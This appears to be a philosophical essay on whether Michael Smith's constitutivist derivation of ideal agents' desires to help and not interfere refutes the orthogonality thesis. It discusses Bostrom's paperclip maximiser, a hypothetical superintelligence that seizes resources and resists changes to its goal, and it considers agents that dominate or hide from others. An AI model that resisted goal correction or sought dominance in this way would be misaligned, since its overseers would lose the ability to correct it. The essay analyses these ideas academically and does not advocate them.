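# Ideal rational agents and highly capable AI systems: does what a fully rational agent must want bear on the orthogonality thesis?

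## What is the orthogonality thesis, and what is an ideal agent?

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any ultimate goal. Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it has since become common in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon count it as one of two premises in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. The other is that AI may reach superintelligence, at which point humans lose control.

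Some work in moral philosophy seems to count against the orthogonality thesis. Michael Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, argues that a perfect specimen of an agent must want, for its own sake, that all agents have the capacities that make them agents, and must also want not to interfere when they use them. It is not obvious what this implies, if anything, about machines that are merely very good at reaching their goals. The answer depends largely on exactly what Smith and the proponents of the thesis have claimed.

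### Almost any intelligence, almost any goal

Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis as the claim that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He adds that an agent of any intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal". The name refers to a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. According to the thesis, almost every region of the graph contains possible agents.

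A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, which often implies some wisdom, and narrower than what some philosophers mean by "rationality". Bostrom chose the word "intelligence" partly to avoid disputes among philosophers about rationality.

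The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, which goes back to Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In Bostrom's story, it could come about because well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing its goals. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. It need not be stupid or hate anyone. It could understand perfectly well why people object to the factories without being at all motivated by their objections.

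In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that at least one possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to facts about itself, and that having this goal adds no difficulty beyond that of making the paperclips. Yudkowsky supports the strong form by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People who took up the offer would have no special difficulty working out which plans yield the most paperclips, and an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake would have to make the same calculation.

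The words "more or less" in Bostrom's statement allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these take up memory. A goal may also have to be integrated into an agent's decision-making to count as the agent's goal, and that takes processing power. An intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, so that combination is possible but unstable. Yudkowsky adds that no agent can achieve a self-contradictory goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and that some designs suit only certain goals. These exceptions don't apply to the paperclip maximiser, because its goal is simple and consistent, and staying intelligent helps it make more paperclips.

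### Possible is not the same as likely

The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Bostrom notes that even if people knew how to build the intelligent part of a superintelligence, the thesis would not imply that giving it a chosen goal is easy in practice. Yudkowsky is also explicit that the thesis claims that at least one possible agent exists and leaves open what anyone would want to build.

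People who defend the thesis usually also hold a belief about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and the two beliefs need separate support. Bostrom, for example, thinks it would be easier to engineer an AI with a simple goal like counting grains of sand than one with human-like values. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states the two claims separately. A superintelligence could "in principle" pursue any ultimate goal, and "in practice" those that come out of current methods can end up with an enormous variety of goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape. The practical claim depends on facts about how developers train AI systems, which the thesis does not cover.

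Critics sometimes treat evidence about which combinations of intelligence and values are likely as evidence about which are possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the paperclip story is highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In evolved creatures the two evolved together, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to expect certain combinations from evolution, and perhaps from processes that resemble it. Refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that no possible process could produce the others.

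The bare possibility still means that anyone who expects a highly capable system to care about human welfare or the moral good needs a reason beyond its capability. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that a trained system can be very good at means-end reasoning without any guarantee that it will care about either.

### Hume on what reason can criticise

Philosophers have long distinguished final goals from other goals, usually calling them intrinsic and instrumental desires. The paperclip maximiser wants paperclips intrinsically. It wants steel and electricity only because it believes that they lead to paperclips, and it would stop wanting steel if it found a way to do without it. Smith, who calls such dependent desires extrinsic, gives the example of a person who wants people to govern themselves democratically because she believes that this causes more pleasure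 and less pain. Evidence that democracy doesn't have this effect would weaken her desire for democracy but not her desire for pleasure over pain. Describing an agent as having desires in this sense doesn't imply that it feels anything. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) defines an agent as any being whose behaviour is complex enough to call for explanation by intrinsic desires and beliefs about means, and he includes magpies and great white sharks.

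David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that an intrinsic desire cannot be irrational. A desire (a "passion", in his vocabulary) does not represent the world as being some way, so it cannot be false, and reason is concerned only with truth and falsehood. He allows two loose senses in which people may call a desire unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that are not sufficient for the end. For example, someone who longs for a fruit because he believes it is delicious loses the longing once he learns that it is not. Even in these cases, Hume says, the judgement is at fault and not the desire. Where there is no such mistake, he thinks no preference is contrary to reason, however selfish or selfless. His examples include preferring "the destruction of the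 whole world to the scratching of my finger" and choosing one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness.

A follower of Hume can therefore criticise the paperclip maximiser for buying the wrong steel, but cannot call it irrational for wanting paperclips.

Two Humean claims are relevant here, and people often confuse them. One concerns motivation: beliefs alone never produce action, because some desire must also be present. Bostrom points out that this would support the orthogonality thesis, since great intelligence could not then lead to good behaviour merely by producing true beliefs about what is good. But he does not rest the thesis on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

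The other Humean claim is that no intrinsic desire is rational or irrational in itself. Smith accepts Hume's view of what moves an agent, and Bostrom cites him among the recent defenders of the Humean theory of motivation. But he rejects this second claim, because he disagrees with Hume about which desires an agent can have without being open to reasoned criticism.

### From chess to ideal agents

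Smith's method belongs to constitutivism, a family of views that try to derive what agents have reason to do from what it is to act or to be an agent. Paul Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, explains the idea through chess. Someone who moves the pieces according to the rules, but doesn't aim at checkmate or at least a draw, is not really playing chess. The aim is part of what makes the activity chess, and it also supplies a standard for choosing moves. If moving the rook brings checkmate closer, the player has a reason to move it, even if she also has other aims, such as prolonging a pleasant game.

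Constitutivists hope that action itself works in a similar way. A person can give up chess but can hardly give up acting, so a standard built into action would apply to everyone. Such a standard is hard to find, because walking to the shop, robbing it and taking a nap have no obvious aim in common. Katsafanas warns that a philosopher can always get rich conclusions by starting from a rich description. If "driving" means operating a vehicle in obedience to the traffic laws, then every driver has a reason to stop at red lights, but only because the definition already includes obeying the law. The philosopher Eric Wiland compared constitutivists to people who claim to pull rabbits out of hats, and *The Magic of Constitutivism* takes up his remark as the challenge to meet.

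Smith argues that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite lives in and off a host, at the host's expense, so some parasites are better than others as parasites, though saying so doesn't imply approval of them. He thinks agents are also a kind with such a standard. In *The Ethics of Agency*, he says agents have two capacities, one for coming to know what the world is like and one for realising their intrinsic desires in it. An ideal agent ranks highest by this standard because it "robustly possesses and exercises maximal agential capacities".

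"Maximal" means that the capacities do not depend on favourable conditions. An ideal agent could find out what its world is like, whatever it is like, so far as the world is knowable. It could also realise its intrinsic desires, whatever they were, so far as they are realisable. A machine that is very good at making paperclips but would be helpless if it wanted postage stamps instead does not have this second capacity maximally. "Robustly" means that the agent also has and uses its capacities in nearby possible circumstances, and not by luck. A machine that reasons flawlessly only because nobody has lied to it is therefore not an ideal agent.

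So an ideal agent is far more than the most capable agent anyone has met, and its definition does not mention kindness or morality. On the Humean picture, an ideal agent could want anything, and each actual agent has an ideal counterpart with the same intrinsic desires that is better informed and better at getting what it wants. Smith thinks this picture contradicts itself, because robustness requires the desires to help and not to interfere.

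The chess comparison only partly fits Smith's view. Everyone who plays chess aims at checkmate, whereas the desires Smith derives belong to ideal agents. He counts sharks and magpies as agents, but does not suggest that they want all agents to have agential capacities. Leffler (2019) allows for both starting points when he describes constitutivism as an appeal to features of agency, "actual or ideal".

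### What an agent would want, ought to do and will do

A sentence about what a rational agent "would" do can mean very different things. Suppose a paperclip machine runs a factory and could raise the factory's output by diverting a nearby town's electricity.

Someone might claim that an ideal agent would not want to cut the town off. This claim is about what follows from being an ideal agent, and philosophers defend or attack it by argument. It could be true even if no ideal agent has ever existed.

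Another claim is that the machine ought to leave the power on. Smith connects this claim to the ideal agent through plans. An ideal agent has a plan for every contingency, including being much less than ideal, and an actual agent has reason to carry out the plan its ideal counterpart has for its circumstances. The ideal agent is thus more an adviser than a model to copy. If it knew exactly how much load the grid could bear, it might safely draw power but still advise a machine without that knowledge not to. According to Smith, such reasons apply only to agents able to understand that ignoring them without excuse or justification leaves one open to criticism. This excludes the sharks and may or may not exclude the machine.

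The remaining claim, that the machine will leave the power on, is a forecast about one system that the machine's behaviour could prove wrong. Bostrom gives three possible grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will do. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a known goal. It may have inherited motives from a human brain it was modelled on. Or it may have instrumental reasons that arise under almost any goal. For example, a machine that needs the townspeople to run its furnaces has an instrumental reason to keep the power on for as long as it needs them.

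## How does Michael Smith derive desires to help and not to interfere?

Smith first tried a different way of showing that rational agents must share some desires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that fully informed people who kept arguing until their desires were coherent would end up wanting the same things. He now thinks this argument fails, and he explains why by inventing two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and Thomas Scanlon. Each tries to make his own views fit together and takes the other's objections seriously, but Shinger ends up with the desires of a utilitarian and Shcanlon with those of someone who rejects utilitarianism. We couldn't say which of them started from bad premises without already knowing what is worth wanting, which the arguing was supposed to settle. Smith concedes that people can have coherent desires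 and still want very different things.

His newer argument assumes nothing about morality and starts from what an agent is. He has published several versions since 2011. They differ in ways that matter, but they share this outline:

1. Agents are a kind of thing that comes with its own standard for better and worse members.
2. An agent is something that can find out what the world is like and realise its intrinsic desires in it.
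3. An ideal agent has both capacities to the maximum and uses them at every moment it exists, and this is not a matter of luck.
4. An agent's earlier self can deceive or damage its later self. An ideal agent must therefore have an intrinsic desire to keep its capacities and an intrinsic desire not to interfere with its later use of them.
5. Other agents can also deceive or damage it. It is therefore secure only among agents who want everyone to have these capacities and who want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
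6. So all ideal agents have these two desires, and they live among other ideal agents.
7. An actual agent has reason to do what its ideal counterpart would want it to do in its actual circumstances.
8. So every agent that can understand reasons has reason to help other agents and not to interfere with them.

To help an agent, in Smith's narrow sense, is to make sure the agent has the two capacities, for example by teaching a child to weigh evidence. Interfering includes lying to people as well as obstructing them, because a lie damages their knowledge of the world.

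### A standard with no moral content

Smith follows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in holding that some kinds of thing have a built-in standard. In the examples from *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (Smith 2013), a good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals things without getting caught. Pebbles and clouds have no such standard, since no pebble is better at being a pebble than any other. Being a good member of a kind is different from being morally good, as the burglar example shows.

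Smith bases his standard for agents on how actions come about. On the account he takes from Hume, a bodily movement is an action if an intrinsic desire and a belief about how to satisfy it produce the movement in the right way. For example, someone who wants the pleasure of a cup of tea and believes the kettle is in the cupboard opens the cupboard. If the kettle is somewhere else, the action fails. A good agent therefore needs to know what the world is like and be able to act on its desires.

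It is not obvious that agents have such a standard, because nobody made human beings for a purpose the way people make toasters. Smith's comparison with parasites partly answers this, since parasites have no maker either and some are still better than others at living off a host. Kathryn Lindeman (2019), in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, defends Smith against several objections but thinks his success depends on showing that agents have the function of realising their desires. She does not try to show this herself.

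### The agent and its later self

The 2013 version of the argument begins with a conflict within a single agent. Suppose a mother has an intrinsic desire to believe that her son is innocent of a crime. Her ideal counterpart shares this desire and can realise its desires in a wide range of circumstances, so it believes that he is innocent even in circumstances where he is guilty. But it also knows what the world is like in a wide range of circumstances, so it does not believe that he is innocent where he is guilty. Since it can't both believe this and not believe it, Smith concludes that Hume's view, which allows an ideal agent to want anything at all, contains a contradiction.

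A follower of Hume could reply that agents get separate scores for knowledge and for realising their desires, and that even the best agent sometimes has to give up some of one for the other. Smith thinks we should accept this only if nothing could reduce the conflict, and he suggests that a further desire could. If the ideal agent's desire not to interfere with its own attempts to know the world is stronger than its desire to hold any particular belief, it will leave itself free to follow the evidence about the son. Smith calls desires like this "coherence-inducing", and he can't think of any other mental state that would work as well. Denying that ideal agents ever want to believe something regardless of whether it is true would also remove the conflict, but it wouldn't save Hume's view, because it also limits what an ideal agent can want.

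Similar conflicts arise over time. The mother might want to believe next year that her son is innocent. Another agent might now want something to happen next year whether or not it will still want it then, and might lay traps for its future self in case it changes its mind. Smith thinks these agents also fall short of the ideal, because an ideal agent must be able to remain ideal, so far as it can control this now.

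In his later papers, Smith relies more on the idea that an ideal agent's success can't be a matter of luck. An agent might know its world and get what it wants today only because yesterday it happened to want to keep its mind in working order and happened not to want to deceive its later self. If its desires had been slightly different yesterday, it would be failing today. Smith argues that something about being an ideal agent must explain why the earlier self looked after the later one. He thinks the "most straightforward" explanation is that every ideal agent has an intrinsic desire to have its capacities and an intrinsic desire not to interfere with its own use of them.

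These desires could fail too when the agent is apathetic or weak-willed, so Smith adds that an ideal agent has self-control. He gives the example of a man who pinches himself whenever he believes he has most reason to do one thing but most wants to do another. The pain changes what he most wants, and he then does what he has most reason to do.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith says that an agent has a failing if it lacks the desires it needs to act reliably on its reasons. A follower of Hume could instead suppose that ideal agents happen to have desires that fit together over time. Smith replies that this leads to a paradox. An agent would need certain desires to act reliably on its reasons, yet nobody could criticise it for lacking them, because on Hume's view intrinsic desires aren't open to that kind of criticism.

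Michael Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith’s Constitutivism*, challenges the assumption that an ideal agent must have what it takes to stay ideal. Many good things do not maintain themselves. A good missile, for example, destroys itself when it reaches its target. Bukoski asks why agents would be different. Without an answer, Smith seems to have chosen a description of agency because it leads to moral conclusions, much as someone might define driving to include obeying the traffic laws.

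Lindeman answers that even a missile's parts must last until they have done their work. Its heat sensor, for example, has to keep working until the missile arrives. An agent is different, she argues, because its work is never finished. She borrows the philosopher Kieran Setiya's distinction between activities that aim at an end point, such as telling a joke, and activities that don't, such as spending time with friends, which may stop but is never complete. Eating a peach ends the desire to eat it, but Lindeman thinks that people's intrinsic desires are for things they never finish doing, like looking after their families and staying healthy. So there is no point after which an agent's capacities can safely wear out.

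This reply works well for agents with desires of that sort, but less well for an agent whose only intrinsic desire is that a certain bridge should open on Friday. Smith allows ideal agents to have desires like this. Lindeman could say that the function of agents in general is to realise intrinsic desires, whatever they are, so even the bridge builder should be ready for other desires. But then the standard requires the builder to maintain capacities it may never use again, and Bukoski can ask again why a good agent must do that. Lindeman also accepts that an agent may bring about its own end, because she doesn't think that ceasing to exist is a way of becoming worse. The standard applies to an agent for as long as it exists and does not require it to exist for longer.

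### From one's own agency to everyone's

The argument so far requires an agent only to look after itself, so a completely selfish agent could accept it. Smith has given several arguments for extending the agent's concern to other agents.

In 2013 Smith argued that other people are relevantly like one's own future self. An agent directly controls only her current beliefs and desires. She can influence what she will believe and want next year, but she can't settle it now just by exercising her reason, and the same is true of what other people believe and want. Smith infers that it would be ad hoc to say that an ideal agent cares about her future self's capacities but not about other people's. Ryan Davis's *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) reports that Smith describes this in *The Magic of Constitutivism* as treating like cases alike. It also describes a related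 argument that Smith made in 2012. Suppose that someone changes so much while thinking through a problem that the person who finishes is not the person who started. According to Smith, the reasons for wanting the thinking to go well remain the same, which would mean that they never depended on its being the same person throughout.

Bukoski objects that my future self obviously differs from a stranger, because my future self is me, or is at least psychologically continuous with me. Smith might say that this difference is irrelevant, but Bukoski thinks Smith gives no account of which differences are relevant. Without one, the claim that the two cases are alike is either unsupported or already assumes the impartiality that Smith is trying to prove.

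Lindeman thinks Smith can do without this claim, because Smith has another argument based on how much agents depend on each other. I can damage my future capacities directly, for example by injuring my brain, or indirectly, by harming someone I will later depend on. If I injure a stranger's hands, I may be injuring the surgeon who would have saved my eyesight ten years later. An agent that wants to help everyone, and not to interfere with anyone, won't harm itself in this way.

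Most strangers will never make any difference to her, but Lindeman replies that an ideal agent must have whatever it might possibly need to remain ideal, however unlikely the need. An agent could in principle come to depend on anyone, so on this view it must care about everyone. Davis similarly argues that if anyone could turn out to matter to an agent's capacities, agents that care about everyone hold their capacities more robustly than agents that care only about those nearby.

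Lindeman argues that an agent has reason to care about everyone for their own sake, rather than helping others only to protect its own capacities. Even a fully informed agent would not know the future, so it could not always tell when harming someone else would end up harming itself. An agent that cares about others in this way doesn't need to work this out.

I don't think this establishes an intrinsic desire to help everyone. It shows that such a desire is good insurance against one kind of danger. But any stranger the agent helps might turn out to be its enemy rather than its surgeon, and later use their capacities against it. Lindeman acknowledges in a note that Smith must explain why helping a future enemy does not count as undermining oneself, if failing to help a future friend does.

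Smith's 2025 version deals with this by proposing that the other agents are ideal too. Smith argues that an agent's success is fragile if it depends on other agents who just happen not to want to deceive or obstruct it, or if the agent got its capacities from people who just happened to want to help. Something about those other agents must explain why they help and do not interfere. He proposes that all ideal agents have these desires about every agent, so nobody in a world of ideal agents has to worry about helping a future enemy.

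This argument has a gap, however. An agent's safety from its neighbours depends on their desire not to interfere with it, not on its own desire not to interfere with them. A selfish agent surrounded by people who would never harm anyone would therefore seem to be just as safe as they are. Smith can reply that the neighbours' restraint is reliable only because it comes with being an ideal agent, so the selfish agent must have it too if it is ideal. This reply works if the neighbours have to be ideal, but an agent might find some other reliable way of protecting itself from them.

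### Agents that dominate or avoid others

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith says that a follower of Hume who wants an ideal agent to be safe among others has to suppose that the others' desires happen to harmonise with the agent's, that the agent dominates them, or that it is causally isolated from them. An agent that dominates others is too powerful for them to obstruct, and an isolated agent is too far away for them to reach, so neither has to care about anyone else to protect itself.

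Smith objects that all of these are fragile. In nearby possible circumstances the others want something different, are stronger, or can reach the agent after all, so they interfere with it and may even destroy its capacities. He argues that ideal neighbours offer better protection because they want not to interfere and have a safeguard if that desire fails. If they somehow lost the desire, they would be open to criticism for lacking it, and they could respond to the criticism by using their self-control, so they would still leave the agent alone.

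It is not clear that domination must be more fragile than relying on ideal neighbours. An agent a thousand times stronger than all of its neighbours combined would remain in control even if they became ten times as strong. An agent that relies on ideal neighbours is in danger if even one powerful neighbour loses both its desire not to interfere and its self-control. Which arrangement is more robust seems to depend on which possible circumstances count as nearby. Smith measures this by how far agents fall short of being ideal, starting with worlds in which they are only a little bit non-ideal. That measure suits his view, because slightly non-ideal neighbours still mostly restrain themselves. Someone who measured by differences in strength could get a different answer.

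A better reply for Smith is that being ideal can't by itself make an agent dominant, because dominance depends partly on how weak everyone else is. Two ideal agents in the same world can't each dominate the other, but each can want not to interfere with the other, so all ideal agents could have this desire just because they are ideal. If an ideal agent's security has to come from something that all ideal agents could share, it can come from mutual restraint but not from domination.

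But it may not have to come from something they could all share. A defender of the dominant agent could say that an ideal agent has maximal power to realise its desires, so if only one agent can have this much power, a world can contain only one ideal agent. Smith's account of maximal capacities does not obviously rule this out. It says that an ideal agent can realise its desires, whatever they are, so far as they can be realised, and two agents with opposed desires limit what each of them can realise. Smith avoids this problem by having the agents share desires that keep them out of each other's way, but a world with a single dominant agent avoids it too.

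An isolated agent raises a further difficulty, since it has nobody to help it. In Smith's 2025 version, agents cannot robustly have their capacities in a world without other agents, partly because those capacities may be the product of other people's efforts. This is true of humans, who need someone to bring them up and sometimes need a doctor, but it is less clear that it must be true of every possible agent. An agent that could repair itself and keep many copies of its memory would have less to gain from other agents and perhaps more to fear from them. Smith would say that its safety still depends on nobody finding it. That depends on what other agents can do, however well hidden it is.

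Smith argues that his conception of an ideal agent makes the agent's success more robust than the Humean conception does, and that it is no less economical, since neither needs anything beyond natural facts. He acknowledges that this does not show his conception is the best one, and leaves that argument to another day. So I think the step from one's own agency to everyone's is the weakest part of the derivation. It is plausible that a community of ideal agents would be very secure, and that its members would have the desires Smith describes. It is harder to show that an agent that is secure for some other reason fails as an agent by being outside such a community.

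### What else an ideal agent may want

An ideal agent can have many desires besides these two. Smith thinks that different ideal agents may choose to live very differently, and that the same agent may live differently at different times, because their other desires are arbitrary. He once worried about this arbitrariness but now thinks it is what lets people choose how to live. His argument allows an ideal agent to want paperclips for their own sake, provided it also wants to help and not to interfere.

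The versions differ on what happens when the desires to help and not to interfere conflict with an agent's other desires. In the 2013 version they are "dominant", meaning they override every other desire an ideal agent might happen to have. In the 2024 paper they are only "suitably strong", and the agent weighs them against its other desires. In 2025 Smith says explicitly that a person's reasons to live a life of their own choosing sometimes outweigh moral reasons. The later view is therefore less demanding, since someone may sometimes have most reason to spend an afternoon painting rather than helping a stranger.

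The two desires also differ in structure. The desire to help is that all agents have the two capacities, no matter who brings this about, whereas the desire not to interfere is specifically about the agent's own conduct. An agent with the second desire therefore doesn't just aim to minimise total interference. If it could prevent two other agents from interfering with people by interfering with one innocent person itself, its desire not to interfere would still count against doing so. This desire covers other agents' use of their capacities only where that use is not itself interference, so it doesn't count against stopping a burglar while he is breaking into a house.

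According to Smith, only agents with fairly sophisticated concepts can have reasons to help and not to interfere, but these reasons concern every agent that can know its world and realise its desires, including infants and many animals. They also cover much of ordinary morality. In one of Smith's examples, a young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema and then doesn't bother to go. He has interfered with her capacity to know the world by leading her to believe something false, and with her capacity to realise her desires, because she spent her evening acting on one that had no chance of success when she could have acted on another.

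It is often unclear how much the two desires require. Causing someone extreme agony interferes with their agency because it leaves them unable to act, while causing them a barely noticeable pain does not interfere. For some pains in between, according to Smith, there is no fact about whether causing them is interference. The relative weights of helping, not interfering and living as one likes are also vague. The best he can say is that an agent should choose the option whose mix of the three is most similar to the mix in a world where everyone is ideal.

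Davis discusses cases in which the two desires conflict. For example, someone may want to take a drug that will damage their ability to think. Stopping them would protect their capacities but interfere with their present use of them. Davis argues that not interfering should at least have priority in such cases, and defends the stronger view that not interfering is always required, while helping is required only sometimes. Smith doesn't adopt a fixed ranking. He thinks further philosophical argument may show more precisely how much weight each desire should have, and that where it doesn't, people need to agree on social rules.

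Bukoski has a related objection to Smith's claim that acts of helping and not interfering are strikingly similar to the acts people ordinarily consider morally required. According to Lindeman, who doesn't try to answer the objection, Bukoski denies the similarity and thinks the resulting moral theory departs implausibly far from ordinary morality. If Bukoski is right, it would be less natural to describe what ideal agents want as morality, but this wouldn't show that they lack the two desires.

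What an agent has reason to do also depends on what the people around it are like. Smith imagines a "brutal apocalypse" in which most people don't care about morality, have no friends, can barely control their impulses and can't change any of this by reflection. He suspects that a decent person in that world would have far fewer obligations to most people, though not none, and could often favour her own friends. So ideal agents, who live among other ideal agents, would not simply advise someone living among dangerous people to act as if everyone were ideal.

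### The ideal agent as an adviser

This is why it matters that the ideal agent is an adviser and not an exemplar, whose conduct others would have reason to copy.

Smith explains the difference with a man who wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. He can eat a chocolate now or an apple that will give him more pleasure in the long run. His ideal counterpart eats the apple. But the actual man finds the chocolate so tempting that he could choose the apple only by causing himself pain, as the man who pinches himself does. If the pain would be bad enough, choosing the apple would leave him worse off by his own standards, so his ideal counterpart would want him to eat the chocolate, and that is what he has most reason to do.

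In the 2013 paper, Smith says that something is good relative to an agent if the agent's ideal counterpart has an intrinsic desire for it. Anything that supports the conclusion that helping is good in this sense is then a reason to want to help. So if the derivation works, it gives everyone who can follow it a reason to want to help. They may still lack the desire their ideal counterparts have, just as someone can have good evidence for a conclusion and fail to believe it.

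Bukoski thinks that even these reasons do not follow, because Smith uses "ideal agent" in two senses. It can mean an excellent specimen of an agent, as a good toaster is an excellent specimen of a toaster, or a fully rational version of a particular person. Smith's earlier work argued that people have reason to do what their fully rational counterparts would want them to do, but his derivation of the desires to help and not to interfere concerns excellent specimens. Unless an excellent specimen is the same as a person's fully rational counterpart, its desires may be irrelevant to that person's reasons.

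Lindeman replies that the two need not have all the same desires, because Smith needs only the claim that a fully rational counterpart has every desire an agent must have to be an excellent specimen. She argues that a fully rational counterpart is supposed to be in an ideal position to judge what is desirable. It must therefore be fully informed, since someone who judged correctly without the relevant information would merely be lucky. Someone who lacked the desire not to interfere with her own thinking would also be lucky to judge correctly, because she might at any time deceive herself to satisfy some other desire. So a fully rational counterpart must have this desire too.

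I find this convincing for the desire not to interfere with one's own thinking, but less so for the desire to help strangers, because a person can usually judge well without that desire. To extend the argument to strangers, Lindeman has to rely again on the claim that anyone's thinking might come to depend on anyone else's.

David Enoch raises a more general problem for constitutivists, known as the "shmagency" objection. He imagines someone who learns that all agents have a certain aim and replies that they don't care about being an agent. They would be just as happy to be a "shmagent", which is like an agent but lacks the aim. Hille Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, summarises the objection as the claim that the nature of agency cannot ground norms with real authority without relying on something else that constitutivism does not explain.

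Lindeman reports in her notes that Enoch, discussing Smith's view in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, asks why anyone should care about the function of agency. She replies that Smith doesn't have to show that anyone must care about it. He only has to show that it explains why there are certain reasons that everyone has, and for this he relies on his separate account of what reasons are. Enoch anticipates this sort of reply. He thinks it offers a linguistic solution to a substantial problem, because it amounts to telling people that they should care since this is what the word "reason" means. Lindeman does not see what is linguistic about it.

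Lindeman seems to want an explanation of why some reasons apply to everyone, which Smith's account would provide if its premises were true. Enoch seems to want an answer for someone who understands the explanation and still asks why they should go along with it. Smith can tell this person that they are open to criticism as an agent, but they may not mind. For the 2013 version, Smith says that people who fail to help are at fault if they had the ability to recognise and respond to arguments like his but didn't use it, and that they have an excuse if they lacked it.

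## If Smith is right, is the orthogonality thesis false?

If Smith's derivation works, every ideal agent wants to help other agents and not to interfere with them. Whether this would prove Bostrom wrong depends on which agents each claim covers. Smith's conclusion may seem to rule out a sufficiently intelligent machine that wants only paperclips, because an ideal agent is presumably very intelligent.

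- Bostrom's claim: for almost every level of intelligence and almost every final goal, there is a possible agent that has both.
- Smith's claim: for every possible agent, if that agent is ideal, it has an intrinsic desire that all agents have agential capacities and an intrinsic desire not to interfere with their use.

Bostrom's thesis requires only one possible agent for each combination of intelligence and final goal. Smith's claim is about what all ideally rational agents want, so it leaves open what other agents want.

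Smith's claim and the orthogonality thesis can both be true. Suppose a machine understands physics, economics and human psychology far better than anyone alive, and wants only paperclips. Suppose also that it falls short of the ideal, for example because a certain computer virus would destroy its memory and it has been lucky not to encounter it. Bostrom says this sort of agent is possible, and Smith's claim doesn't rule it out. Smith even relies on there being agents without the two desires, since he wants to show that people who don't care about others still have reason to help them.

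A claim about every agent could refute the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* mentions work on AI morality by A. Kornai that builds on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that all agents must follow a principle of respecting one another's rights to freedom and well-being. If this means that every agent actually behaves that way, a paperclip maximiser that kills people is impossible and the orthogonality thesis is false. Smith's conclusion is much weaker. It applies only to ideal agents, and even they can want paperclips as long as they also have the other two desires.

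An argument from Smith's claim to the falsity of Bostrom's needs a premise that connects intelligence with being ideal. The simplest is that every agent above a certain level of intelligence is ideal, in which case no agent above that level could lack the two desires. It would also be enough if every agent above that level had the ideal agent's desires, even if it fell short of the ideal in other ways. It would not be enough if more intelligent agents only tended to want what ideal agents want. People would then have less to fear from AI, but the orthogonality thesis would still be true as long as exceptions were possible.

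Smith's argument in *The Moral Problem*, which he has since given up, came closer to a bridge premise because it was about how people's desires would change as they got better at moral argument. In his newer derivation, he makes no claim about how agents change as they improve.

### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom has a reply to philosophers who think reason requires certain desires. He says he stated the thesis in terms of intelligence because some philosophers use "rationality" for a "normatively thicker" concept, one with more evaluation built in. Suppose there are objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand, and that nobody can understand them without being motivated to act on them. Bostrom says an agent could still have "impeccable instrumental rationality" while lacking some other faculty that belongs to "rationality proper".

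Bostrom's example is a man invented by Derek Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), who cares about pleasure and pain in every part of his future except future Tuesdays. When a Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone does, but beforehand he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day, and he has no further reason for this preference. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't take sides, because he needs only the claim that the man could still be intelligent. For instance, the man could be superb at comparing hospitals and getting a Tuesday appointment for agonising surgery when the alternative is a slight headache on Wednesday.

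*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* draws the opposite lesson from the same man. It argues that if he were fully rational, he would recognise that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is, and would start caring about all his days equally. It then moves from a fully rational man to a being ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann. But Bostrom's point is that being fully rational and being very smart may be different things, so the argument also needs the premise that enough intelligence brings with it whatever the man is missing.

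Sharon Street doubts that the man has to be missing anything. Her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends what she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics", agents whose values are very strange but fit together perfectly. She thinks an agent's reasons for acting depend on the values it happens to start with, so such an eccentric makes no mistake.

In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell reports that Street distinguishes two versions of Parfit's man. In one, his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets having booked the surgery. His earlier selves plot to put the pain on Tuesday, and his Tuesday self tries to get out of it. In the other, he doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy, and imagines that some odd evolutionary history has made him feel detached from pain during regular periods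 that coincide with Tuesdays, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. She argues that once we imagine Indy in detail, he no longer seems obviously irrational, because he doesn't suffer from his pain in the ordinary way.

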